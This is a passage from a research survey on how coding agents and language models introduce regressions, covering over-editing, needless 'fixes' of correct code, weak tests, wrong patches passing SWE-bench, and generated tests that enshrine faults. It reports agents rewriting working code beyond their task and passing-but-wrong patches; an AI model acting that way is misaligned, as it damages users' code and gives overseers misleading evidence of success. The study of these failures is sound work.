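Out-of-date written information can also cause damage. Many projects keep a file called AGENTS.md with instructions for coding agents. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested what happens when this file contradicts the code. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Claude Code never rewrote existing code to match the file, and adding one sentence of instruction stopped Codex CLI from doing so. Codex CLI was treating the file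 as its instructions, so it is debatable whether anyone had asked for the change.

If missing information causes regressions, supplying it should reduce them. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) gave an agent a map from each source file to the tests that depend on it. The agent used a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B and attempted 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Its patches broke 6.08% of the pass-to-pass tests without the map and 1.82% with it. Telling the agent to write tests first, without giving it the map, raised the figure to 9.94%.

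Most of the improvement comes from two astropy problems, which account for 402 of the 562 tests that the agent broke without the map. With the map, the agent broke 12 tests on one of these problems and submitted no patch for the other. If we leave both problems out, the rates are 1.8% without the map and 1.7% with it. The share of patches that broke at least one test did not fall either (30.2% without the map, 33.3% with it). The map may have prevented very large regressions on the two astropy problems, but there is little sign that it prevented ordinary ones.

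### Faults found in correct code

A model may also change working code because it treats the code as broken. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) studies this by repeatedly asking models to fix the same program. In each round the model receives only the current program and a request to fix it, and its output becomes the input for the next round. With *whole-file edits*, the model writes out the entire program again. With *single-block edits*, it picks the most important bug and replaces one passage. It can also answer that there is no bug.

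The programs were C++ submissions to 20 competition problems, typically about 40 lines long. A program counted as correct if it passed every hidden test within the time limit. The study defines two probabilities:

- The *repair rate* α is the probability that an incorrect program is correct after the next round.
- The *damage rate* β is the probability that a correct program is incorrect after the next round.

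The table shows both rates under *greedy decoding*, where the model always outputs the most probable next piece of text. Each rate covers all rounds of a run, so runs that start from correct code also include attempts to repair code the model broke.

| Starting code | Type of edit | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: repair | Gemini: damage | Qwen2.5-7B: repair | Qwen: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Single block | 0.062 | 0.293 | 0.041 | 0.424 |
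| Correct | Whole file | 0.040 | 0.165 | 0.016 | 0.099 |
| Incorrect | Single block | 0.023 | 0.261 | 0.004 | 0.440 |
| Incorrect | Whole file | 0.101 | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.063 |

In the first row, Gemini repaired about 6% of incorrect programs per round and damaged about 29% of correct ones. If these rates held in every round, the share of correct programs would settle at α/(α + β), or about 17%, even if every program started out correct. Actual runs can stop earlier, for example when the model finds no more bugs. Repair exceeded damage in only one setting, where Gemini made whole-file edits starting from incorrect code (0.101 against 0.073). When the researchers added some randomness to the choice of text, all the rates fell, and damage exceeded repair in every setting.

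Greedy decoding gives the same output whenever the input is the same, so a run that returns to an earlier program will repeat itself forever. Some runs settled on a program that the model stopped changing. Others entered a cycle of adding and removing the same changes, and some of these cycles alternated between a correct and an incorrect program. Cycles were longer and more common with single-block edits. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a model may have one preferred way of writing a given program, which it can produce when writing the whole program at once but not when patching someone else's version.

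To look inside the Qwen model, the researchers collected programs that it confidently classified as buggy and programs that it confidently classified as free of bugs, and averaged its *activations* (the numbers it computes internally) for each group. The difference between the two averages is a *steering vector*, which they could add to or subtract from the activations while the model ran. Subtracting half of the vector stopped the editing, so every correct program survived and every incorrect one stayed incorrect. Adding half of it produced slightly more rounds of editing, but the model then tried to replace passages that were not in the program, which ended the run. The researchers built the vector from the model's classifications, so it tracks how the model classifies code rather than whether the code has bugs. The experiment suggests that this classification controls the editing, but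 it doesn't explain why the classification is so often wrong.

Both models are small, and short competition programs are unlike most software. The models also worked without a stated goal or any memory of earlier edits. A coding agent normally has a description of the problem, can run the program and can read the project's history.

Agents make unnecessary edits even with those advantages. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) asked agents to solve 200 problems from SWE-bench Verified in code that already contained the developers' fixes. The right response was to edit nothing beyond tests and documentation, but the five models tested changed other code in 35% to 65% of cases. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone under different instructions.

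| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Problem description only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to solve the problem | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is absent | 80.5% | 88.5% |

A mistaken belief in a bug explains only part of this. Under the last two instructions, Sonnet acknowledged about equally often that the bug was already fixed (79.5% and 81.0% of runs), but it left the code alone much more often when told it could. Gloaguen and colleagues call the tendency to edit anyway an action bias. They suspect, but did not test, that it comes from training on tasks that nearly always require a change. When the code contained an incorrect fix that needed more work, permission to do nothing also made Sonnet less likely to make a meaningful edit (18.7% of cases, compared with 29.3% without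 it).

In nearly half of the runs where Sonnet edited the code needlessly, at least one of its changes had no effect on behaviour.

### Over-editing and rewards for correctness

A model that has found a real bug may still rewrite far more than the repair requires, which researchers call *over-editing*. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured it on 400 short Python functions, adding one or two small faults to each so that the smallest repair was to reverse them. In one example, changing one line was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, most of them to validate and convert inputs. Both repairs passed all five tests.

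A repair's excess is the number of tokens (names, operators and other units of code) it changed, divided by the function's length, minus the same figure for the smallest repair. Across 50 combinations of models and settings, the average excess was 0.195. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced it by 33%, to 0.131, and raised the share of repairs that passed the tests by 2.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, the excess nearly halved, from 0.299 to 0.159. But models still make unnecessary edits when told not to. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* found that leading models passed more than 76% of its tests, but that fewer than 45% of their edits were necessary even when the prompt asked for minimal changes.

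One suspected cause is *reinforcement learning* from tests. A model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely. A one-line repair and a complete rewrite earn the same reward if both pass. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, trained small models this way to repair programs in Python and Verilog, a language for designing circuits. The models solved more problems as training went on, but their edits grew until the number of changed lines exceeded 60% of the length of the original program.

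Their remedy, PRepair, takes the size of the edit into account. An incorrect repair still earns 0, but a correct one earns

1 − β × P,

where P lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for edits that change more lines than the other correct attempts at the same problem. (This β is a penalty weight, not the damage rate.) The penalty applies only if enough of the attempts pass, so that the model doesn't learn to make small edits before it learns to make correct ones. In the main Python experiment, the threshold was 80% and β was only 0.05. Such a small penalty can work because the training method compares attempts at the same problem with one another. If all of them pass, only the size of the edit separates them.

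The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model. A repair counts as "small" if it passes the tests and changes no more lines than the reference repair.

| Training | Python: correct | Python: correct and small | Verilog: correct | Verilog: correct and small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
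| Edit-aware reward | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

There is strong evidence that a reward for passing tests can enlarge edits, but the effect isn't universal. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) used this reward to train newer models on bugs confined to a single line. During training, the smallest model's average edit grew from 3.9 lines to 8.3. On new problems, however, its average edit fell from 15.3 lines before training to 13.8 after, and the next larger model's fell from 13.7 to 11.9. The models were already over-editing before this round of training, so it cannot be the original cause. How much a similar reward contributed to over-editing in commercial models is unknown.

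### Do smaller edits cause fewer regressions?

Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of working repairs. In 94.8% of the pairs with a clear verdict, the developers found the repair with less excess editing easier to review. Smaller edits plausibly also break less, since code that a model leaves alone keeps working unless it depends on something that changed. The study did not measure regressions directly, but among 530 repairs that passed the tests and rewrote far too much, models labelled 34.7% as changing outputs, side effects or how the function modifies its inputs. The labels don't show whether any caller relied on the old behaviour.

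The main example in Ke and colleagues is also weaker than it seems. A function should round halves away from zero, but the buggy version turns 14.5 into 14 and −14.5 into −14 because `floor` and `ceil` are swapped. The model with the edit-aware reward exchanged them. The model rewarded only for correctness rewrote the whole function, after which 14.5 gives 15 but −14.5 still gives −14. The rewrite is an incomplete repair, not a regression, because negative halves were already wrong. Ke and colleagues also criticise the rewrite for ignoring empty strings, but the original fails on those too, because it tries to convert the text to a number before it reaches the line that handles an empty string.

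Zhan and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They asked models to debug 1,512 programs that were already correct and counted how many failed their tests afterwards. They compared a reward based only on passing tests, the size penalty from PRepair, and their own reward, which checks whether edited lines were needed. For this check, they replace the repair of one fault in the reference solution with the model's edit and run the tests. The reward rises for faults the model repaired and falls for edited lines that the repair did not need.

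| Training | 4B model: lines edited | 4B: correct programs broken | 9B model: lines edited | 9B: correct programs broken | 27B model: lines edited | 27B: correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 15.3 | 19.3% | 13.7 | 18.7% | 7.4 | 15.5% |
| Tests only | 13.8 | 17.8% | 11.9 | 11.4% | 7.9 | 12.6% |
| Tests and size penalty | 3.7 | 18.8% | 3.5 | 13.5% | 2.7 | 16.6% |
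| Tests and needed lines | 3.0 | 13.5% | 3.0 | 11.8% | 2.6 | 11.1% |

The "lines edited" columns come from a separate set of buggy programs. At every model size, the size penalty cut the number of lines edited by about two thirds or more compared with training on tests alone, but the model broke more correct programs. Training on tests alone made all three models more likely to edit correct code and less likely to break it. The reward for needed lines did best on the smallest and largest models, and about as well as tests alone on the middle one. Its edits were only slightly smaller than those under the size penalty, so edit size cannot explain the difference in how often the models broke correct programs.

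The bug-fixing loop provides similar evidence that a small edit in the wrong place can break a program as thoroughly as a rewrite. Starting from correct programs, Gemini's single-block edits had a damage rate of 0.293, compared with 0.165 for its whole-file edits. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of edit size, because the single-block prompt also told the model to look for one most important bug.

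Zhan and colleagues also ran the 27B model as an agent on repositories that already contained the developers' fix. The model broke 11.0% of them before the extra training, 13.1% after training on tests alone and 8.9% after training with the reward for needed lines. They report no figure for the size penalty in this experiment, so the results don't show whether smaller edits alone would have reduced the breakage.

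## Why can a wrong edit pass every test?

Tests can miss a wrong edit in three ways. They may never run the changed code, they may run it only on inputs where it still gives the right result, or they may trigger a wrong result but never check it.

### Coverage and what it leaves out

*Line coverage* is the share of a program's executable lines that the tests run. *Branch coverage* is the share of outcomes they exercise at its decisions, so each `if` counts twice, once for true and once for false. Take a function that computes a delivery charge:

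```python
def shipping(weight, member):
    cost = 5
    if weight > 10:
        cost = cost + 4
    if member:
        cost = 0
    return cost
```

Suppose a function called `shipping` returns a delivery price of 5, plus 4 for parcels over 10 kilograms, or 0 for members. One test checks that `shipping(12, True)`, a 12-kilogram parcel sent by a member, returns 0. This test executes every line, so line coverage is 100%, but branch coverage is 50% because both `if` conditions are true. If a model deletes `cost = 5` and writes `cost = 9` inside the `if` that checks the weight, the test still passes. But the function crashes when a non-member sends a parcel of 10 kilograms or less, because `cost` has no value.

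A second test, which checks that `shipping(3, False)` returns 5, catches this mistake and raises branch coverage to 100%. The table shows two wrong edits that still pass both tests. One changes `> 10` to `>= 10`, and the other changes `+ 4` to `+ 40`.

| Call | Tested? | Original | With `>= 10` | With `+ 40` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `shipping(12, True)` | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `shipping(3, False)` | Yes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
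| `shipping(10, False)` | No | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| `shipping(12, False)` | No | 9 | 9 | 45 |

The `>= 10` edit passes every test because no test uses a parcel of exactly 10 kilograms. The `+ 40` edit also passes, even though a test runs the faulty line. The heavy parcel in that test belongs to a member, so the function resets the charge to 0 before returning it.

A test can also ignore the result. If it calls `shipping(12, False)` and never checks the answer, it passes unless the function crashes, and a coverage tool still counts every line it ran as covered. Side effects are also easy to leave untested. A test of a function that saves a file might check the return value but never open the file.

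Low coverage therefore shows where tests are missing, but high coverage is weak evidence that they would notice a fault.

### Mutation testing

*Mutation testing* directly measures whether tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of a program, called *mutants*, each with one small fault, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests *kill* a mutant if at least one of them fails. Otherwise the mutant *survives*. Both wrong edits in the table are typical mutants, and a programmer who saw them survive would know to add the two missing calls.

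Some mutants survive because they contain no fault. This loop adds up a list:

```python
i = 0
while i < len(xs):       # mutant: while i != len(xs)
    total += xs[i]
    i += 1
```

Since `i` starts at 0 and goes up by one, it always reaches the length of the list exactly, and both versions stop there. The mutant is *equivalent* to the original, so no test can kill it. The fair score for a test suite is

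killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants),

but no algorithm can decide equivalence in general, so no tool can find all the mutants to subtract. Somebody has to inspect the survivors, or accept a score that may be too low. The score also depends on how closely the mutants resemble real mistakes. Swapping one operator is a poor imitation of a model that replaces a loop with `list(set(xs))`.

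*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) used mutants to compare tests for problems in SWE-bench Verified. The tests that grade the requested change killed 77.1% of the mutants, while existing regression tests in the files where agents had added tests killed only 45.6%. Both figures may be somewhat low, because some surviving mutants may behave the same as the original code. The agents' own tests killed 68.1%, including some mutants that the grading tests missed.

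### How many random tests would find a rare fault?

Suppose an edit gives the wrong result on a fraction p of inputs, and each test draws its input at random, independently of the others. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so n tests all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs that fail (p) | Missed by 21 tests | Missed by 1,000 tests | Missed by 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
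| 1 in 10 | 11% | almost never | almost never |
| 1 in 100 | 81% | 0.004% | almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 37% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 90% | 74% |

The earlier edit that replaced `xs[len(xs) - n:]` with `xs[-n:]` fits the third row. On a list of 999 items, `n` can take 1,000 values, and the new code is wrong only for `n = 0`. If each test used a random `n`, 21 tests would almost certainly miss the fault, and 1,000 tests would miss it more than a third of the time. A programmer who routinely tests zero would find it with one test.

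Programmers choose typical cases, boundaries and inputs that caused trouble before, rather than drawing test inputs at random. This can make a small suite far better than the formula suggests, but it can also make the suite worse if several tests repeat the same typical case, because the later ones add almost nothing. Automatic test generators, or *fuzzers*, don't draw inputs independently either. Many build new inputs by altering earlier ones, especially those that reached new branches of the code.

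The value of p also depends on how the inputs are drawn. For the slice, it is 1 in 1,000 on lists of 999 items but 1 in 10 on lists of nine. So the formula helps us judge how much confidence a given number of passing tests justifies, but it can't give the chance that a particular suite missed a particular fault.

### Differential fuzzing of 4,368 rewrites

*Differential fuzzing* runs the old and new versions of a program on many generated inputs and compares the results, treating the old version's results as correct. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) applied this method to Python code that six models had rewritten.

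The originals were reference solutions from three standard sets of programming exercises: all 164 functions in HumanEval, 100 functions from MBPP and 100 complete programs from APPS. Six models each received every solution with two prompts, one for faster code and one for simpler, more concise code, which gave 4,368 rewrites. Both prompts included an instruction to return the original unchanged if the model couldn't make the change safely.

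Generated inputs are useful only if the program is supposed to accept them. In earlier work, Dristi and Dwyer had GPT-4 infer the constraints on each exercise's inputs, including the type of each argument and the relations between arguments, and checked its answers by hand. For the slice, the constraints would require `xs` to be a list and `n` to be a whole number between 0 and the length of `xs`. Google's fuzzer Atheris then generated inputs that satisfied the constraints, 2,000 for each function and 1,000 for each complete program.

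They counted a rewrite as non-equivalent if any output differed. One mismatch is enough to refute equivalence, provided that the input belongs to the domain and the program always gives the same output for the same input. The fuzzer can report a difference on an input that no caller would use if its constraints are too loose, or miss a real difference if they are too tight. For example, constraints that limited `dedupe` to lists of numbers would hide the `dict.fromkeys` version's failure on nested lists. The versions may still differ even if all the outputs agree, since a test with 1,000 random inputs has a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects one input in 1,000.

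Dristi and Dwyer analysed 3,538 rewrites, after removing those that timed out or did not compile, and found that 933 (26%) were not equivalent to the original code. For each model, the table gives the non-equivalent share as two figures, the first for simplifying code and the second for speeding it up.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS | All rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 24% / 27% | 36% / 51% | 40% / 42% | 35% |
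| StarChat2 | 26% / 32% | 33% / 32% | 46% / 35% | 34% |
| CodeLlama | 33% / 31% | 24% / 23% | 27% / 16% | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 13% / 18% | 27% / 18% | 30% / 28% | 22% |
| Olmo-3 | 19% / 14% | 13% / 9% | 44% / 28% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 9% / 20% | 16% / 27% | 20% / 29% | 19% |

Across all models, prompts to simplify code and prompts to speed it up both led to non-equivalent code about 26% of the time. But GPT-4o changed the code's behaviour more often when it tried to speed code up, in all three sets, while Olmo-3 did so more often when it simplified.

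Dristi and Dwyer then ran the exercises' own tests on the non-equivalent rewrites.

| Exercises | Tests per exercise | Rewrites analysed | Non-equivalent | Non-equivalent but passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 | 69 (20.7%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 | 42 (21.6%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 | 91 (22.4%) |
| Total | | 3,538 | 933 | 202 (21.65%) |

The tests caught nearly four out of five non-equivalent rewrites. If every rewrite that matched the original under fuzzing also passed the tests, about 7% of the passing rewrites were non-equivalent.

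APPS has seven times as many tests per exercise as MBPP, yet its tests missed a slightly larger share of wrong rewrites. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many APPS tests repeat the same paths through the program. The mix of faults could also explain the result. If four fifths of wrong rewrites failed on every input and the rest failed on one input in 1,000, three random tests would miss 19.9% of all wrong rewrites and 21 tests would miss 19.6%. The first test would catch every rewrite that always fails, and the next 20 would catch almost none of the others. The APPS programs are also longer and more complex, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tests.

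Dristi and Dwyer left inspecting the 202 undetected cases to future work, so nobody has confirmed how many would matter to a caller. Their definition requires identical outputs, so it could count a harmless rounding difference as a change. They may also have missed some regressions, because they removed rewrites that timed out, and some of those may never finish. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, since 100 APPS programs, six models and two prompts allow at most 1,200 rewrites, but 1,265 are listed.

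The models are weak by 2026 standards. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the other five have between 13 and 32 billion parameters. Some may not have been trained to follow instructions. The study links to a version of CodeLlama that Meta's *CodeLlama-13b-hf* describes as a base model, separate from the instruction-following version. Ai2's *Olmo 3* also lists the linked version of Olmo-3 as a base model. A base model is trained to continue text, so the instruction to leave unsafe code alone may have had little effect on it. This can't explain all the failures, because GPT-4o does follow instructions and still changed behaviour in 19% of its rewrites. The links also may not match the models that were run, since the one for StarChat2 leads to an earlier model, StarChat-beta.

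### Wrong patches that passed SWE-bench

Researchers met this problem before language models wrote patches. Earlier tools for *automated program repair* generated many candidate edits to a faulty program and kept one that passed the tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2015 on how such edits can *overfit* the tests, passing them without repairing the fault. The field calls a patch *plausible* if it passes the tests and *correct* only if it actually works.

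SWE-bench has this problem because its tests come from the projects' own changes. Developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so they had little reason to consider mistakes that other fixes might contain. Audits of SWE-bench have found examples of all three gaps.

Some tests that would catch a regression never run. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem, as Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* They ran all of each project's tests on 877 passing patches from three coding agents, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed tests that the developers' fix passes. In one case, an agent had to make Django save session data in an older format under a certain setting. Its patch passed SWE-bench's tests but failed a test in another file for the function that reads the older format, apparently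 because the format the patch wrote did not match the one the function reads.

Other patches run through the tests but fail on inputs that the tests don't include. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, give an example from seaborn, a plotting library. A function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values had to cope with missing data. One agent's patch removes the missing values from each column separately. In simplified form:

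```python
ys = without_missing(data["y"])
xs = without_missing(data["x"])
if len(xs) != len(ys):
    raise ValueError(...)
```

The patch passes the official test, in which both columns have missing values. But if only x has missing values, the columns end up with different lengths and the function raises an error. This is an incomplete fix rather than a regression, because the function could not handle missing data before.

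Wang and colleagues describe a patch that did remove working behaviour. SymPy, an algebra library, refuses to create a point with imaginary coordinates. With automatic evaluation switched off, it wrongly refused ordinary points too. The agent CodeStory made the check conditional. In simplified form:

```python
# before
if has_imaginary(coords):
    raise ValueError(...)
# after
if evaluate and has_imaginary(coords):
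    raise ValueError(...)
```

The patch passes the official tests because ordinary points now work. But with evaluation off, the library also accepts imaginary coordinates, which it used to reject correctly. The tests don't cover that case.

A test can fail without affecting the grade. SWE-bench extracts results from the text that the tests print, and its program for this misread entries that ran over two lines. For one Django problem, it recorded "Regression for #9362", a line of description, as the name of a test. *UTBoost* corrected the program and found 79 wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified that had counted as passes because of such errors. New tests exposed 92 wrong patches, two of them already among the 79, for a total of 169. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of problems, the total was 176.

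### How many passing patches are wrong?

The audits give widely different estimates of how common such patches are, mainly because they used different methods to find them. An early manual check, *SWE-Bench+* (2024), examined an agent built on GPT-4. Its figures for SWE-bench Verified work out to 14 wrong and 11 incomplete fixes among 112 that had passed the tests.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write additional tests that would pass on the developers' fix and fail on the agent's patch, or the other way round. These tests showed a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference is not necessarily a mistake, because a problem description often allows more than one solution. They inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 wrong patches solved the problem but broke something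 unrelated. Combining the inspection with the projects' own tests, they estimate that about 11% of passing patches were wrong.

*SWE-ABS* describes the most thorough search. GPT-5 wrote new tests for all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, using the problem description and the developers' fix. The system then traced which nearby lines could affect the changed code or depend on it, and requested more tests wherever the tests had not run those lines. Finally, GPT-5 wrote mutants, which are patches meant to be believable but wrong. Three models voted on whether each mutant was equivalent to the developers' fix, and GPT-5 added tests to reject the ones that weren't.

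The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests (19.8%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The first of these new tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 problems. Extending coverage raised that to 198, and adding tests against mutants raised it to 251. Running more lines therefore helped much less than checking for particular mistakes. But the first new tests targeted unusual cases and may have filled many coverage gaps, so these numbers don't measure how many faults were in code that the original tests never ran.

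| Audit | Passing patches | How it looked for mistakes | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Bench+* | 112 | Inspection by hand | 22%, including incomplete fixes |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | All of the project's tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | Also generated tests and inspection of a sample | About 11% (estimate) |
| *UTBoost* tests | 11,041 | Generated tests | 1.0% |
| *SWE-ABS* tests | 11,041 | Generated tests, coverage and mutants | 19.8% |

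The last two rows cover the same patches, so the difference between 1.0% and 19.8% comes entirely from the tests. Neither figure is the true rate, because weak tests miss wrong patches and strict tests can reject correct ones. *SWE-ABS* found that its new tests for 53 of the 500 problems demanded details specific to the developers' fix, and corrected those tests. Leaving out the 53 problems entirely lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683 (15.2%).

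Some of the remaining verdicts also depend on which inputs are permitted. One task was to pass a database password to PostgreSQL in a new way. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but 25 patches skip this step. They pass the original test, which uses the password `'secret'`, but fail the new one, which uses a number. If Django permits only text passwords, these patches are correct.

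Few of these figures isolate functional regressions. The 68 failures that Wang and colleagues found by running all the project's tests come closest to doing so. In a sample of 100 patches that the *SWE-ABS* tests rejected, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes, but these categories don't show whether a patch broke existing behaviour or failed to add a new feature correctly.

Project maintainers are stricter still. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 patches for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected the developers' own fixes. Their reasons included breaking other code in the project, failing to solve the problem and poor style, so the result is better evidence of whether a patch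 is ready to use than of whether it is wrong. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Harder problems don't necessarily come with better tests. On 150 problems from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, the *SWE-ABS* tests lowered agents' scores by 16.5 percentage points on average, compared with 14.6 on Verified. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's problems are broken. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main defect in only 4.1% of all problems in a review assisted by AI agents, and in 9.4% in a review by engineers. The other broken problems mainly had overly strict tests or unclear or misleading descriptions. These shares are low compared with the results from *SWE-ABS*, but OpenAI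 was looking for serious defects, whereas *SWE-ABS* counts a problem if its new tests reject even one patch.

### Running the tests that an edit could affect

The tests that Wang and colleagues ran already existed, so an agent could have found those regressions before submitting its patch. Large projects can have too many tests to run after every edit, and running only the tests near the changed file misses indirect effects. Tools for *regression test selection* try to pick the tests that a change could affect. Some record which files each test uses when it runs, and others trace calls and imports in the source code.

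The map in Alonso and colleagues' *TDAD*, which gave an agent a list of relevant tests for each source file, uses the second approach. It treats files, functions, classes and tests as points in a network and links them wherever one contains, calls, imports, tests or inherits from another. Each test then gets a score for its connection to the changed code:

score = 0.7 × weight + 0.3 × confidence.

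The weight depends on the kind of connection and the confidence on how reliable such a connection usually is. With the default settings, the scores are:

| Connection to the changed code | Weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test exercises it directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| The test depends on the same file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| The test reaches it through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
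| The test imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The system keeps the highest-scoring tests, up to 50. Alonso and colleagues chose the numbers by judgement and then tuned them by trial and error. The agent looks up the file it has changed, runs the tests listed for it and fixes any failures.

The agent broke fewer tests with the map, but most of that improvement came from the two astropy problems. With the map, it also submitted fewer patches (74 instead of 86) and solved fewer problems (29 instead of 31). In a second experiment, which used another model and 25 problems, no patch broke a test with or without the map, so that experiment adds no evidence about whether the map reduces regressions. Both experiments used small models, and Alonso and colleagues did not test for statistical significance.

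A map built from source code also misses connections that arise only when the program runs, such as when Python looks up a function by a name stored in a variable. Even a perfect map only helps select from the tests a project already has. It would link the faulty version of `dedupe` that uses `list(set(xs))` to the test on `[1, 1, 2]`, but that test would pass.

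## Can a model catch its own mistakes?

If a project's tests are too weak to catch a wrong edit, a model can write more of them. It can also review the edit, or judge whether the old and new versions behave the same way. Each check depends on some idea of what the program should do. If the model gets that idea from the edited code, it may approve whatever the code does.

### Tests that protect a fault

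A typical test generator shows a language model the new code, runs each test the model writes and keeps only those that pass. If a test fails, the model revises it or the tool discards it. This is reasonable when the code is right, because a failing test must then contain a mistake, but if the code is wrong, it removes the tests that would have exposed the fault.

Suppose a model has replaced the loop in `dedupe` with `list(set(xs))`, and a generator then writes tests for the new version:

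```python
assert dedupe([3, 1, 2]) == [3, 1, 2]    # fails, so the model revises it
assert dedupe([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]    # passes, so the tool keeps it
```

The second test defines the regression as expected behaviour. If somebody later restores the original order, the test fails and the fix looks like a regression.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, call this a *fault-enforcing test*. They measured how often a generator produces one, using 145 pull requests from the Python libraries SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They created artificial faults by mutating the code around each change, and kept a mutant only if the project's own tests missed it and a model could write a test that detected it. The first condition imitates a faulty change that a project has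 already accepted, and the second removes mutants that contain no real fault.

Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, but never the correct version. It had up to six turns to produce a test that ran the changed lines and passed. The researchers ran its final test on both the faulty and the correct version and sorted the results into four categories.

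| Category | On the faulty version | On the correct version | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

An ordinary test generator discards tests that fail on the code it is given, so it would have discarded every test that revealed the fault. The researchers kept those tests to see what this filtering removes. Of the tests the generator would have accepted, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas enforced the fault, and the rest could not detect it.

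In one SciPy example, the injected fault reverses a check for a missing optimiser, so calling the function with its default settings raises an error. The generated test passes only if that error occurs. Depending on the project, 37% to 57% of the fault-enforcing tests also require an exception.

These percentages apply only to code that already contains a fault of this kind, so they don't measure the share of fault-enforcing tests in an ordinary project. The study also used only one model, and a stronger one might notice more of the faults or be better at making its tests pass.

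Running each new test on the code from before the pull request as well would help. In 99.8% of the cases the researchers could compare, that older code did not behave as the fault-enforcing test required. A tool could therefore flag any test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. It would also flag tests of changes the developer wanted, so somebody would still have to compare the flagged tests with the request.

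### Do later changes remove these tests?

To check whether ordinary development would remove fault-enforcing tests, Charoosaei and colleagues reinserted each fault after every later pull request in their sample and reran its test. By the last pull request, 83% to 91% of the tests still accepted the fault. Nearly all the others left the experiment because developers had rewritten the faulty code. The projects' own tests failed on the fault at some later point in 36% of cases in SciPy, 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

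The experiment's design makes fault-enforcing tests likely to survive. The real projects never contained these faults, so no user could report one and no developer could fix it. Later changes could disable such a test only by chance, which is rare, so the experiment can't measure how long one would last once people ran into the fault.

The researchers also combined faults in one code base. Starting from one pull request, they stepped through the later ones and added at most one fault at each, together with its fault-enforcing test. The longest simulated histories ended with more than 20 faults. At the end, tests still enforced an average of 83% to 92% of the faults, depending on the project. The faults seldom interfered with one another. In 44,974 test runs, other faults made a test reject its own fault only 55 times. The researchers could show that the projects' own tests caught between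 14% and 30% of the accumulated faults. Charoosaei and colleagues call this a deliberately adverse stress test, and it doesn't model how real faults build up.

### Tests written after the code changes

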